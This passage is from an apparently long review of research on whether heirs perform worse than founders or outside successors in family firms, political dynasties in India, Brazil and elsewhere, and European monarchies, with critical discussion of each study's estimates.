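Kustec and colleagues suggest that insiders absorb their parents' beliefs about how to run the business, while outsiders see other ways of doing it. Outsiders had typically worked at larger firms, with 23 employees on average compared with fewer than 8 at the firms they took over. They also made more changes when they arrived. Their firms' assets grew by about 19% relative to the comparison firms, debt rose, and more of the existing managers and staff left. The workforce at insiders' firms shrank by about 5%.

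Among sons, returns were 0.65 points higher for each previous outside employer and 0.18 points higher for each year spent away from the family firm. Adjusting for either factor narrowed the gap between inside and outside sons from 2.2 points to between 1.4 and 1.7 points, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

The other possibility is that outside employers had picked the abler heirs. Talented heirs get offers from other companies, while those whom nobody else would hire can still work for their parents and eventually succeed them. The number of previous employers would then reflect talent, and working elsewhere might have taught the heirs nothing useful. Outsiders were more likely than insiders to have a bachelor's degree (33% compared with 26%) and to come from a job as chief executive (14% compared with 8%). The gap remained when Kustec and colleagues accounted for sons' schooling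 and experience as chief executive, but these are crude measures of ability.

Limiting the comparison to sons, or to first-born sons, shows that insiders did not do worse merely because they came from a smaller pool of relatives. It doesn't rule out talent as an explanation, because brothers can differ greatly in talent, and the abler one may be the one who leaves.

When a parent's death forces the timing of a succession, heirs working elsewhere can't time their return to when the firm is about to grow. But the more talented heirs may still have been the ones who found outside jobs, so these cases don't separate experience from talent either. To do that, researchers would need something that pushed heirs into outside jobs regardless of ability, such as a hiring boom in the year they left school.

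In *Leave the family firm before you lead it*, Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson argue that outside work is a useful signal even if it partly reflects innate ability. The signal can help a family choose between two grown children. It is less helpful for deciding whether to send a weak son away for ten years, because that depends on whether outside work itself would make him a better manager.

An earlier draft by Kustec and colleagues reported a similar gap between hired chief executives promoted from within and those recruited from other firms, so growing up in the owner's family can't be the whole problem. Firms may do better under someone who has worked elsewhere, or under someone another employer also wanted.

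### Adopted heirs in Japan

Japanese families can widen their choice of heirs by adopting a grown man. Adoption in Japan is usually a contract between adults, in which the new son takes the family's name and agrees to carry it on in return for an inheritance. He must be at least a day younger than his new parent. Of the roughly 81,000 adoptions Japan registered in 2000, 98% were of adults.

Osamu Matsuda was a 28-year-old bank employee when the head of the carmaker Suzuki adopted him in 1958. He married one of the family's daughters, joined the company and became its president twenty years later. When he chose his own heir, he passed over his son, who worked at General Motors, for a son-in-law he considered more capable.

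Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues (2013), in *Adoptive expectations*, followed 1,367 listed Japanese companies from 1962 to 2000. They grouped adopted sons with sons-in-law, because business families often arranged their daughters' marriages to bring in talent. The table shows returns on assets in percentage points. The first column adjusts for size, age, debt, industry and year, and the second adjusts for a similar set of factors that includes past performance.

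| Who was in charge | Return compared with non-family companies | Change at the hand-off, compared with a hired successor |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | +1.16 | |
| Adopted heir or son-in-law | +0.90 | +3.01 |
| Blood heir | +0.34 | +0.78 |
| Hired manager in a family company | +0.05 | 0 |

Companies run by adopted heirs and sons-in-law earned returns 0.56 percentage points higher than those run by blood heirs, and the change in returns at succession was 2.23 points more favourable. Both differences are statistically significant, but the second is implausibly large for companies that earned 4.6% on average. The second difference is based on only 42 successions and covers only the two years before and after each one. When Mehrotra and colleagues separated adopted sons from other sons-in-law, the adopted sons' lead over blood heirs was similar in size but could have been due to chance.

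The most obvious explanation is talent. Adopted heirs and sons-in-law were twice as likely as blood heirs to have attended an elite university that admits students purely on merit. This fits the American finding that only heirs from less selective colleges underperformed.

A wider pool can't be the whole explanation, because hired managers come from an equally wide pool and did worst. A manager adopted as heir gained influence over a family shareholding worth about $87 million on average, and he stayed in charge for about 18 years, compared with 6 for a hired manager. These rewards may have given him more reason to build up the company. But a strong candidate may also prefer a company with good prospects, which would make adopted heirs look better than they were.

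Blood heirs and adopted heirs had equally long careers at the top, so job security alone doesn't seem to make heirs careless. This is evidence against the simplest version of moral hazard. But adopted heirs had to compete for the position, and people who work hard to get a job may keep working hard once it is secure.

The possibility of adoption may also improve blood heirs' performance. A son who knows that his father could replace him has a reason to study and work, and a father who can adopt doesn't have to appoint a hopeless son. Either effect could explain why Japanese blood heirs did no worse than hired managers, while Danish heirs did worse. Blood heirs' companies were somewhat more profitable in families that had previously used an adopted heir or son-in-law than in other families, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Mehrotra and colleagues do not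 try to separate the effect of the threat of replacement from that of passing over weak sons.

The researchers tried to isolate cause with instrumental variables, including whether the family had a biological son and whether it had previously chosen an adopted heir or son-in-law to run the firm. The results were broadly similar. As in the Danish study, though, having a son may affect the company in ways other than through the choice of successor.

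### How many hours family chief executives work

Bandiera, Lemos and colleagues (2018), in *Managing the family firm*, found that among 1,114 chief executives, those from the controlling family worked 9% fewer hours than hired ones. The researchers coded the executives' diaries and added up the time spent on each activity, which is probably more reliable than asking people how hard they work.

The chief executives ran manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. An earlier study by Bandiera, Prat and Sadun (2014) of 356 chief executives of listed firms in India found that family chief executives worked 8% fewer hours than professional ones. Firms whose chief executives worked longer were more productive, more profitable and faster growing.

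In the larger study, the difference in hours accounted for 18% of the performance gap between family and hired chief executives. If the same share applied to the 1.1-point gap in Norway, shorter hours would explain 0.2 points. Even this estimate assumes that long hours cause good results, but chief executives may instead work longer because their companies are growing.

Family chief executives might also work less because their firms need less of their time. To test this, Bandiera and colleagues looked at how working hours changed with the weather and with sporting events, which make a day off more or less tempting. The results suggested that family chief executives either valued leisure more, which inherited wealth would explain, or were freer to take it, which moral hazard would explain.

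Bandiera, Prat and Sadun also report that the gap in hours was larger in countries where inheritance law favours keeping wealth concentrated. This fits the Carnegie conjecture, but such laws can also leave one heir with enough votes to be safe from dismissal. The study compares family chief executives with hired ones, so it doesn't show whether heirs work less than founders did.

### Relationships that are hard to pass on

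The Norwegian results don't settle whether every successor loses something when a founder leaves. Fan, Jian and Yeh (2007), in *Successions in Emerging Markets*, looked for such losses in 217 successions at listed companies in Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan. The companies' shares trailed the market by 56 percentage points on average in the five years before the hand-off, and fell only another 3 points behind over the next four years.

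CUHK Business School misreads this as a loss of 56% of the companies' value. If the market doubles while a company's shares rise by 44%, the company trails by 56 points without losing any value. A shortfall can also exceed 100 points, as it did in Hong Kong, where companies trailed by an average of 126. In Taiwan the shortfall was 31 points, and companies in Singapore beat the market by 22.

Most of the shortfall came before the successor took charge, so his management can't have caused it, although investors' expectations that he would do badly may have. Another possible cause is the outgoing leader. Shares did better after the hand-off when the departing leader was a founder, which Fan, Jian and Yeh take as a sign that founders stay too long. Jenter and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from share prices after old chief executives died.

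Companies that chose a relative did worse before the hand-off than those that chose a hired successor. The difference disappeared once Fan, Jian and Yeh accounted for the successor's education and experience and for things that might make a company hard to pass on. Shares did worse when the outgoing leader was the founder, when several people had founded the company and when many relatives helped to run it. Companies in industries that need many workers also did worse in the last three years before the hand-off, possibly because employees were personally loyal to the old leader.

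These are indirect measures of lost relationships. A company with several founders or many relatives in management may suffer because those people quarrel over who gets what, even if the successor knows everything the founder knew. The measure of how many workers a company needs came from American industry data, so it doesn't measure how well a particular founder got on with his staff.

Changes in companies' accounts provide further evidence. A founder whose banker trusts him can explain a bad year in person, but his successor may have to persuade the bank with published figures. Fan, Wong and Zhang (2009), in *Founder Succession and Accounting Properties*, studied 231 successions in the same three economies. After a succession, companies made smaller discretionary adjustments to their reported profits and, by one of two measures, recognised losses sooner. The adjustments shrank more when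 a founder left than when a later leader did.

This fits the idea that companies could no longer rely on the founder's reputation and contacts. But founders may also have used obscure accounts to hide poor results, and a new leader has less reason to protect them. Fan, Wong and Zhang think this less likely, partly because companies with less educated founders made larger adjustments. They assume such founders depended more on personal skills and contacts, which is plausible but hard to check.

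China Motor Bus in Hong Kong shows how such a loss could happen. Its co-founder, Ngan Shing-kwan, sat on the colony's Executive and Legislative Councils and was known for treating his employees well. His daughter, a lawyer, took over daily operations in the mid-1990s. According to Fan, Wong and Zhang, her tough style damaged relations with officials and staff and contributed directly to the loss of the company's remaining bus routes in 1998. The company then turned to property development. But Hong Kong had passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, so her father's connections might have lost much of their value even if he had stayed in charge.

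Relationships like these could also be a reason to choose an heir. In *The family business map*, Bennedsen, Fan and colleagues (2015) argue that families run their own firms because they can contribute things that outside managers can't. An heir may keep some of the founder's contacts that a hired successor would lose. Families in the East Asian data chose relatives more often when the business relied heavily on workers or bank loans.

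### Talent explains more of the gap than knowledge

The Norwegian and Japanese studies both support selection as the reason some heirs do worse than other successors. The stronger heirs in Norway had found jobs outside the family firm, and those in Japan had usually been chosen to join the family as adults. Both groups had to convince someone who was not their parent at the time.

The Japanese results also make it less likely that spending years inside a firm is harmful in itself. Osamu Suzuki worked at Suzuki for two decades before he became president, and Japanese families often chose heirs from among their star managers. The Norwegian insiders may therefore have struggled because nobody had tested them, rather than because they knew the firm too well. Outside experience could still help, since many adopted heirs had also grown up and studied away from the family business.

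The study of working hours suggests that weaker effort explains a smaller part of heirs' poorer performance, but it doesn't show whether wealth or job security reduces their effort. The East Asian evidence suggests that firms lose valuable relationships, but mainly because the founder leaves, so this would also happen under a hired successor.

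## Elected political dynasties

According to George, villages in India gained a little when the founder of a political dynasty represented them and lost more when an heir did. His study is the fullest attempt to measure the effects of founders and heirs separately. He attributes a large part of heirs' poor performance to weak effort, whereas the evidence from companies pointed mainly to a lack of talent.

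Dynasties have become more common in Indian politics. In 1952, 0.7% of members of the national parliament had a parent or spouse who had served before them, and by 2014, 9.8% did. Members have some influence over living standards in their constituencies. Each gets about $1 million a year for local projects such as water pumps, and is supposed to hold a quarterly meeting where local officials report on their progress.

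George measured results by ranking villages from poorest to richest, using official data from 2011–12 on earnings, brick houses, fridges, phones and vehicles. He compared founders and heirs separately with politicians from outside dynasties. The difference between the two comparisons roughly shows how much performance falls when an heir takes over from a founder.

### What politicians pass on to their children

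In George's model, children inherit only part of their parents' ability to govern and only part of their political capital, such as a well-known name. Ability runs from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. If children inherit half of their parents' advantage over the average, a politician with an ability of 0.9 will have a child with an expected ability of 0.7.

Political capital consists of loyal voters, who support a politician however badly she performs. If a term in office wins her the loyalty of 10% of voters, she needs 44% of the rest to win again. An heir who gains the same 10% in office and inherits another 5% needs only 41% of the remaining voters.

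Delivering a public service takes less effort for an able politician. Voters can't observe ability directly, so they judge politicians by what they deliver, which gives politicians a reason to work. Towards the end of a career this reason disappears, unless the politician has a child who might run, because voters will judge the child partly by the parent's record. The model therefore predicts that politicians who hope to found a dynasty will perform better than others.

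In theory, heirs should perform worse. Running for office is costly, which deters most people with little ability, but inherited votes improve an heir's chances enough to tempt a weaker candidate to run. An heir with a safe seat also gains little by working hard. If an heir would otherwise have no real chance of winning, though, inherited votes can make victory possible and give the heir more reason to try.

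In the model, politicians can affect voters only by serving the public, but real politicians can also hand out jobs and favours. A founder might use these to build a group of loyal voters for his children. George accepts that in that case founders could be either good or bad for development.

### Heirs who narrowly won

To measure the effect of heirs, George looked at national and state elections since 2003 in which the top two candidates were an heir and someone from outside a dynasty. He compared villages where the heir narrowly won with villages where the heir narrowly lost. In races decided by less than five percentage points, the heirs and their opponents had similar education, wealth and electoral experience, and the villages had similar public services before the election.

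Each year under an heir lowered a village's wealth rank by about 2.5 percentile points. One standard deviation of exposure to heirs, about five years or a full term, would lower it by about 12 points, for example from the 50th percentile to the 38th. Education, health care and sanitation were also worse under heirs. Voters rated heirs about 15 percentiles lower than other politicians and were most critical of their effort.

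The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Each year under an heir appeared to reduce the share of households living in brick houses by 3.9 percentage points. That adds up to almost 20 points over a five-year term, but only about 30% of village households had a brick house. Few brick houses disappear in five years, so a gap that large would have required an extraordinary building boom in the other villages. Households under heirs were also less likely to own a phone, but they were not reliably less likely to own a fridge and were, if anything, more likely to own a vehicle.

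Night-time light, measured by satellite, can change faster than housing. It grew about 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly where an heir had narrowly won. When George compared only villages in the same subdistrict, the difference was half as large and could have been due to chance.

*Inherent Quality or Nepotism?* (Tantri and Thota, 2018), another study of close Indian elections, had similar results. Heirs did worse on economic growth, crime, the use of development funds and their work in parliament, and they did not do better on any measure.

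### Adjusting for unusually weak heirs

The 12-point loss applies only to heirs who barely won despite a famous name, so heirs in general could do less damage.

To correct for this, George used changes in parties' popularity. Suppose an heir wins by 1 percentage point in a year when her party's other candidates in the state gain 4 points on average and her rival's party loses 3. Without those swings, she would have lost by 6 points. Another heir also wins by 1 point, but in a very bad year for his party, and would normally have won by 10. Both races were close, but he is much more like a typical heir than she is.

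| Heirs in the comparison | Change in wealth rank for each year under an heir (percentile points) |
|---|---|
| Would have lost without the party swings | −4.0 |
| All heirs in close races | −2.5 |
| Would have won without the party swings | −1.7 |
| Would have won by about the median margin of 9.5 points | −0.6 |

The median heir therefore did about a quarter as much damage as heirs in close races, or 3 points over a term instead of 12. The smaller figure is a better guide to how much damage heirs usually do, but it assumes that party swings have no effect of their own on villages. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, a party that gains votes across a state also gains control of public money and sends it to its own members' constituencies. George found no sign of such an effect.

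George also got a smaller estimate from boundary changes. When India redrew its constituencies in 2008, some villages that no founder had represented were moved into an heir's constituency. Their wealth rank fell by 0.3 points a year relative to villages that were not moved, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. George argues that housing had little time to change by 2011–12 because the new boundaries took effect in 2009. This is reasonable, but it also makes it harder to believe that heirs who won narrowly since 2003 had such a large effect on housing.

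### How inherited votes weaken effort

The 2008 boundary changes also allowed George to test for moral hazard by comparing the same heir's work with more and with fewer inherited votes. Anurag Thakur, for example, inherited the constituency of Hamirpur in northern India from his father, Prem Kumar Dhumal. In his first term, Thakur represented exactly the area his father had. After the changes, 11% of the constituency was new to the family, so Thakur had to win over the voters there himself.

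The comparison is between terms served by the same person, so the heir's talent can't explain the difference. For every 10 percentage points of extra overlap with the father's old constituency, an heir won about 1.1 points more of the vote and was 0.14 points less likely to complete a local development project. For the median heir, whose overlap is 60%, that implies 6.6 points of inherited votes and a completion rate 0.84 points lower than with no overlap. Heirs as a whole were 2.4 points less likely than other politicians to complete a project, so moral hazard accounts for 0.84 ÷ 2.4, or 35%, of the gap. George rounds this to 40%.

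In his introduction, he gives a much larger effect of 2.8 points for every 10 points of overlap. This must be a mistake, because it would make moral hazard seven times as large as the whole gap.

The test works only if politicians did not choose the new boundaries to suit themselves. A commission of two judges, one of them retired, and the Chief Election Commissioner drew the new boundaries. In *Redrawing the Lines*, Iyer, Weir and Ostermann (2026) examined the redrawing of state constituencies in 23 states and found it largely neutral between politicians. This gives George's test some support, although the test uses national constituency boundaries.

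Experience is a more serious problem. An heir's overlap usually fell when the boundaries changed, so his terms with less overlap came later, when he knew the job better. He might have completed more projects for that reason alone. George controls for election year when estimating the effect on votes, but doesn't list this control for projects. The estimated effect on votes is also only borderline significant.

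Other evidence supports the idea that heirs have less to gain from good work. Politicians from outside dynasties who performed better in office, according to voters, won substantially more votes at the next election. Heirs' votes hardly changed with their performance. An heir's share of the vote also had a correlation of 0.24 with the parent's, compared with 0.58 between one politician's results in different elections. (This does not show whether holding office creates the family's advantage.)

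The 40% is a share of the gap in completed projects, and it doesn't apply to the much larger differences in village wealth. About 83% of projects were completed anyway, and projects are only a small part of what affects a village's wealth.

### Why company heirs face different incentives

An heir whose family controls a company can be impossible to dismiss, but George points out that politicians have no formal power over voters. An elected heir with a 6.6-point advantage can still lose, and the advantage shrinks when new voters join the constituency.

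This should give elected heirs more reason to work than company heirs have. But they lose less by neglecting their work. An heir whose family owns half of a company bears half the loss when its profits fall. A member of parliament loses almost nothing personally when a village goes without a water pump, unless he loses votes over it. Ownership may therefore keep company heirs working even when nobody can dismiss them. This could be why there is better evidence for moral hazard in politics than in companies, where heirs with extra shareholder votes did about as well as other heirs in the American data.

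Moral hazard can also explain more of the drop in performance from founder to heir in politics than in companies, where the heir usually holds the same votes as the founder did. A politician who founds a dynasty has to win his first election without inherited votes, so his heir starts with an advantage the founder didn't have.

### Sons-in-law and sons with brothers

Weak selection probably explains some of the remaining gap. Sons-in-law were 4.4 percentage points more likely than sons to complete a development project. That exceeds the 2.4-point gap between heirs and other politicians, so sons-in-law may have done better than politicians from outside dynasties. A politician whose son lacks talent can bring a capable son-in-law into politics instead, as Japanese business families did with their companies.

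Sons also did better if they had more brothers. Among heirs with the same number of siblings, each additional brother was associated with a 0.4-point higher completion rate. Women make up only 9% of candidates in Indian elections, so a brother, unlike a sister, usually gives the family another possible heir. The effect is small, and it would take six additional brothers to close the gap between heirs and other politicians.

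George doesn't consider either result a definitive test of selection. A son-in-law often has a different surname and may inherit fewer loyal voters, so he may have to work harder even if he is no more talented than a son. This objection applies less to the result for brothers, who share a name. But a son with several brothers may also work harder because one of them could replace him.

### Founders who hope for an heir

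Founders' effects are difficult to separate from their heirs' because heirs usually take over the same constituency. George therefore studied villages that new boundaries had moved to a neighbouring constituency before the heir entered politics, so that the founder had represented them but the heir had not. He compared them with villages in their new constituency that no dynasty had ever represented.

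Each year under a founder raised a village's wealth rank by about 0.3 points, or 1.5 points for one standard deviation of exposure. Villages that had been under a founder also had more schools and better transport. Moving to a new constituency had no effect by itself.

Together, the estimates for the founder and the median heir suggest that performance is about 0.9 points of wealth rank a year lower under the heir than under the founder. A third of the difference comes from losing the founder's advantage, and the rest from the heir doing worse than a politician from outside a dynasty. The calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different villages and periods.

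The founders' advantage may partly be luck. A politician counts as a founder only if a relative later wins a seat, which is more likely if the politician's own career was successful. George acknowledges that good harvests or a strong economy could make a politician look effective and help him found a dynasty. Regression to the mean would then account for part of the fall in performance from founder to heir.

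George tested whether politicians work harder when they hope to have an heir by comparing members of parliament who had a son with those who had the same number of children but only daughters. Having a son roughly doubled the chance of founding a dynasty, from 1.5% to a little over 3%. Politicians with a son were 2 percentage points more likely to complete a project and 6 points more likely to hold the quarterly meeting with officials, which took place only 39% of the time. Voters also rated them more highly. Politicians with a son were no more likely to buy votes, so they don't seem to have built their families' support that way.

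A comparison of first-born sons with first-born daughters, the method used in the Danish company study, gave similar but less certain results from a much smaller sample. The method is also less reliable in India than in Denmark, because some Indian parents have used sex-selection technology since the 1980s.

Few of these politicians founded a dynasty. Only about 3% of those who had a son had an heir in parliament. If the prospect of an heir explains their extra effort, it must have motivated many politicians whose children never entered parliament. That is possible, since they could not know how their children's careers would turn out, but having a son might also have changed their behaviour for other reasons.

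### Early gains and later losses

Places where past members of parliament had a son spent more years under both founders and heirs. George used whether these members had a son as an instrument to estimate the net effect of dynastic rule, and found that each additional year of it lowered a village's wealth rank by 1.6 points.

He puts the loss from one standard deviation more dynastic rule at 7 points in his introduction and conclusion, but at about 12 in his detailed results. The larger figure follows from a standard deviation of 7.8 years and a loss of 1.6 points a year.

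Even 7 points looks too high. Villages with any dynastic rule had spent an average of 7.4 years under founders and 8.4 under heirs. If founders add 0.3 points a year and the median heir subtracts 0.6, the average loss is about 0.2 points per year of dynastic rule. If we use the heirs in close races instead of the median heir, the loss rises to 1.2 points, still less than the 1.6 that George estimates directly.

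The direct estimate is fragile for the same reason as the Danish one. Each year under a politician with a son led to only 0.06 more years of dynastic rule, so the calculation multiplies the raw difference between villages, and any bias in it, by about 17. One likely source of bias is the extra effort of fathers whose sons never won a seat. That effort would benefit villages without creating a dynasty, making dynastic rule look less harmful than it is. Other effects of having a son could bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

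A plain comparison shows no relationship between years of dynastic rule and village wealth. George suggests that dynasties are more likely to arise in richer places, which would hide the damage they do.

The timing of the effects is better evidence than their size. While the first generation was in office, places whose representatives had sons developed faster than places whose representatives had only daughters. The first group then fell behind, especially between 1989 and 2009, when most of the heirs entered politics. By the end of the period, it was poorer and had fewer public services.

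Places that elected politicians with sons did better at first and worse later, but neither effect appeared in strongholds of India's Communist parties, which discourage dynasties. A lasting difference between places, such as more conservative attitudes where politicians with sons won, would not easily explain the reversal or the Communist exception.

### Brazilian mayors who did no worse

In Brazil, mayors from political families performed about as well as other mayors. *Political Dynasties and the Quality of Government* (Rios Rivera, 2012) compared towns where a candidate from a political family narrowly won the 2004 mayoral election with towns where one narrowly lost.

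During the 2005–2008 term, Rios Rivera found no difference between heirs and other mayors in two measures of effort, their success in obtaining discretionary grants and how much they worked on zoning laws. Heirs did not employ more staff, hire less educated staff or invest less, and average incomes in their towns grew at the same rate as in other towns. Heirs were about 3 years younger than other mayors and equally likely to have a degree. They were also 6 to 11 percentage points more likely to be women, a large difference given that only 11% of all mayors were women.

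These results don't rule out a modest gap. Rios Rivera inferred family ties from surnames, so he probably counted some unrelated people as heirs, which would make the two groups look more alike. He also studied a single term, while George found that the effects of dynasties in India changed over decades.

Brazilian heirs may also have had less protection from voters than Indian ones. The Brazilian heirs spent between 41% and 51% more on their re-election campaigns than politicians from outside dynasties, but were no more likely to win. Rios Rivera concludes that voters preferred non-dynastic candidates. If heirs had to spend more just to have an equal chance of winning, they would have risked defeat by neglecting their work.

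This might be partly because Brazilian law bars relatives from directly succeeding a mayor, although families often got around the ban. George suggests in *Good Fathers & Lemon Sons* that stopping children from running in their parents' old constituencies could discipline dynasties, because much of the inherited advantage is local. The Brazilian results fit this idea but don't test it, since the same law applied to every town.

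### Families that hold several offices in the Philippines

In the Philippines, members of one family often hold several offices at once. Dulay and Go, in *When running for office runs in the family*, argue that this makes it easier for a mayor to carry out her policies, because a relative holds an office that a rival might have used to oppose them. The policies won't necessarily make the town richer.

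Dulay and Go tested the argument by comparing mayors who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. An article for Action for Economic Reforms, a Philippine policy group, describes their study and concludes that the data do not necessarily support the belief that dynasties are always bad for the country's progress.

These families can include founders as well as heirs, so the study does not directly test inheritance. If Philippine founders are as beneficial as Indian ones, their results could mask worse results under heirs.

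Philippine families also use relatives to keep an office when term limits force a member out, and women often enter politics this way. Labonne, Parsa and Querubin found no difference in policy between towns with male and female mayors from dynasties, according to Political Science Now's *Dynastic Politics and Democratic Discontent*. One possible reason is that the family decides the policy whichever member holds the office. In that case, passing the office to a relative would change little, because the founder would still be in charge.

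### Money for the district without growth

*Dynastic Politicians* (Asako, Iida and colleagues, 2015) presents a model in which inherited advantages help heirs win elections and obtain more public money for their districts, but the model predicts that the local economy will do worse under them. The researchers tested it with Japanese data from 1997 to 2007. George lists the paper among several studies of heirs, which usually find short-run harm to the economy.

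In *Dynastic Legislators and Electoral Competition*, an earlier version of their paper, Asako, Matsubayashi and Ueda (2010) concluded that dynasties make elections less effective at choosing good representatives. Voters may have good reason to support an heir who brings in more money than a newcomer could. But such heirs would score well in a study that measured performance by the money they brought home, even if the local economy was shrinking.

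Pakistani heirs may also win votes with help that does little for growth. Mirza, Malik and Platteau found in *Entrenched Political Dynasties and Development Under Competitive Clientelism* that areas of Punjab province grew more slowly after narrowly electing a member of an entrenched dynasty. They argue that these politicians provide goods and services that protect people's lives rather than improve them. A poor family might value that protection highly.

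The International Growth Centre's *Do political dynasties hinder development?* reports that dynastic politicians in Pakistan also responded poorly to the 2010 floods. Development spending was 10.9% lower in flooded areas with dynastic politicians than in areas with neither floods nor dynasties. But this comparison combines the effects of dynasties and floods, and the floods could have delayed building projects under any politician.

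## Long-run records of monarchs, family firms and fortunes

A family can hold power for centuries whether or not it uses that power well. Every king of France from 987 until the Revolution of 1789 descended from Hugh Capet, and strong and weak kings alike passed on the crown. Researchers have to follow families for longer than most studies of heirs' performance do to find out whether power itself shrinks with each succession.

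The historian Ibn Khaldun argued in the *Muqaddimah*, which he wrote in North Africa in 1377, that a ruling dynasty rarely outlives three generations of about forty years each, because each generation is weaker than the last. In his account, the first generation wins power because hardship has made its members tough and loyal to one another. Their children settle into city life and leave authority to a single ruler. The grandchildren know only luxury and depend on others to defend them, until a hardier group takes over.

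Ibn Khaldun argued from examples and did not count dynasties. Hugh Capet's descendants reigned for almost seven times as long as Ibn Khaldun's limit for a dynasty. The American company data also did not show decline continuing from one generation to the next, since firms with a third-generation chief executive were worth about as much as firms with no founding family.

### Why some monarchs kept their thrones

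Rulers and their families are especially vulnerable when power passes to a successor. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes the deaths of European monarchs between 1000 and 1800 as violent moments that often led to civil or international war.

A ruler who names no heir gives his supporters little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because they expect a fight after his death. But naming an heir gives that person a reason to get rid of him. Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, addresses both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, and a son is usually young enough to wait, whereas a brother close to the king's own age may never reign unless he seizes the throne.

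Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested this idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic rivals murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign (years) | Average age gap to successor (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 22.3 |
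| Election, usually by nobles and from within a royal family | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 15.3 |
| Agnatic seniority, under which the king's eldest brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 9.6 |

Primogeniture spread as Europe became more orderly, so some of the difference could reflect the period. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore compared each state only with itself, before and after it changed its succession rule, and allowed for parliaments, foreign threats and general trends. A monarch's risk of being deposed was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election.

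Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture. The coding may also favour newly adopted rules, because Kokkonen and Sundell counted a new law only if a later succession followed it and the successor kept his throne for at least a year. An attempt at primogeniture that collapsed at once would therefore not count.

A deposition can leave the family in power, as when a king's brother seizes the throne. A later book by Kokkonen, Sundell and a co-author looked at whole dynasties. According to Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, the book found that in 27 monarchies, primogeniture was associated with longer reigns, longer dynasties and fewer civil wars when the crown changed hands.

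States with primogeniture also lasted longer. Of the 19 that used it throughout their existence, 10 were still independent at the end of the period, eight had joined another state peacefully, usually because one person inherited both thrones, and one, Mallorca, had been conquered. All 11 states that never adopted primogeniture lost their independence, nine of them to foreign invaders. But several of those nine, including Serbia, Bosnia and the Byzantine Empire, fell to the Ottomans, and a different rule of succession might not have saved them.

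When states first adopted primogeniture, which chooses a king by birth order, foreign enemies seem to have become more likely to depose their monarchs. This disadvantage turned into an advantage only after 200 to 300 years. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that primogeniture often produced inexperienced or inept kings, who did badly in war until the benefits of domestic peace had built up. They call this evidence tentative. If they are right, primogeniture helped keep families in power even though it was a bad way to select rulers, contrary to what Ibn Khaldun's account would suggest.

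### What weak heirs cost their states

Monarchies allow a direct test of how much an heir's ability matters, because the crown usually passed by birth regardless of talent. Ottinger and Voigtländer's *History's Masters* (2025) studies European monarchs from the 10th to the 18th century, starting with ratings by Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist. In the early twentieth century, Woods graded hundreds of royals using the judgements of historians and contemporaries. He rated the intellect of 123 rulers as clearly good, 128 as clearly bad and 88 as neither. He also graded how their 13 states had fared, based on finances, trade, law and order, the armed forces and other conditions.

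Woods graded both the ruler and the reign, so he may have overrated the ability of kings whose countries prospered. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore added two outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion: the changes in a state's territory and urban population during the reign.

They used inbreeding as an instrument for a monarch's ability. Royal families married one another for centuries, and children of close relatives have a higher risk of genetic disorders that can impair the mind. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins, 12.5% for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for a child of siblings.

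Carlos II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.36%. Half of this came from his parents being uncle and niece, and the other half from marriages between relatives in earlier generations. He did not speak until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Woods called him an "imbecile". He died without an heir, which ended the rule of the Spanish Habsburgs and set off a struggle for the throne. Carlos III, who became king in 1759 and under whom Spain prospered, had a coefficient of 3.9%, and Woods thought him "enlightened, efficient, just, and sincere".

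Across all the states, a ruler whose inbreeding was one standard deviation higher had an ability rating about 0.29 standard deviations lower, and the state's territory grew by 4.7% less during the reign. If inbreeding affects territory only through ability, a ruler one standard deviation more able adds about 16% to the territory (4.7 ÷ 0.29). By the same calculation, such a ruler adds 14% to the urban population and raises Woods's grade for the state by 0.8 standard deviations.

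These effects are large. On Woods's scale, a clearly capable ruler is about 2.3 standard deviations above a clearly incapable one, a gap that would amount to well over a third of the state's territory. The estimates varied between versions of the study. NBER's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2021), which summarises an earlier draft, puts the effect of one standard deviation on territory at 10%.

The result is nevertheless more convincing than the nine-point loss in the Danish company study. The calculation multiplies errors by a little over three, compared with more than ten in the Danish study. The 95% confidence interval for territory runs from about 7% to 25%, and an ordinary comparison of able and less able rulers gives 11%, well within that range.

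Royal families might have married close relatives when their states were in trouble, and the next ruler would then have inherited both problems. To test for this, Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the "hidden" inbreeding from earlier generations, which the parents could not have worked out, and the results were no weaker. Ruler ability also had similar effects when they allowed for each ruler's place in his dynasty, so the results don't simply reflect founders who were both more able and less inbred than their descendants.

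More capable rulers fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles. The urban population under their rule grew mostly because they acquired new towns, and the towns they already had did not grow any faster.

Ruler ability declined slightly over the centuries because royal families customarily married relatives and inbreeding built up. The decline resembles the decay Ibn Khaldun described, but company founders' children rarely have closely related parents. The study compares heirs with one another, so it shows how much harm a bad heir can do, but not whether heirs are worse than founders or outsiders.

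Parliaments seem to have removed the effect of a monarch's ability on the state's performance. Ottinger and Voigtländer rated the limits on each ruler's power on a seven-point scale, using the years before the reign so that the ruler's own conduct could not affect the rating. Where those limits were weak, a ruler one standard deviation more able added about 14% to the state's territory. Where they were substantial, the estimate was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In England, able monarchs did better than less able ones before 1600, but not afterwards, as Parliament gained power.

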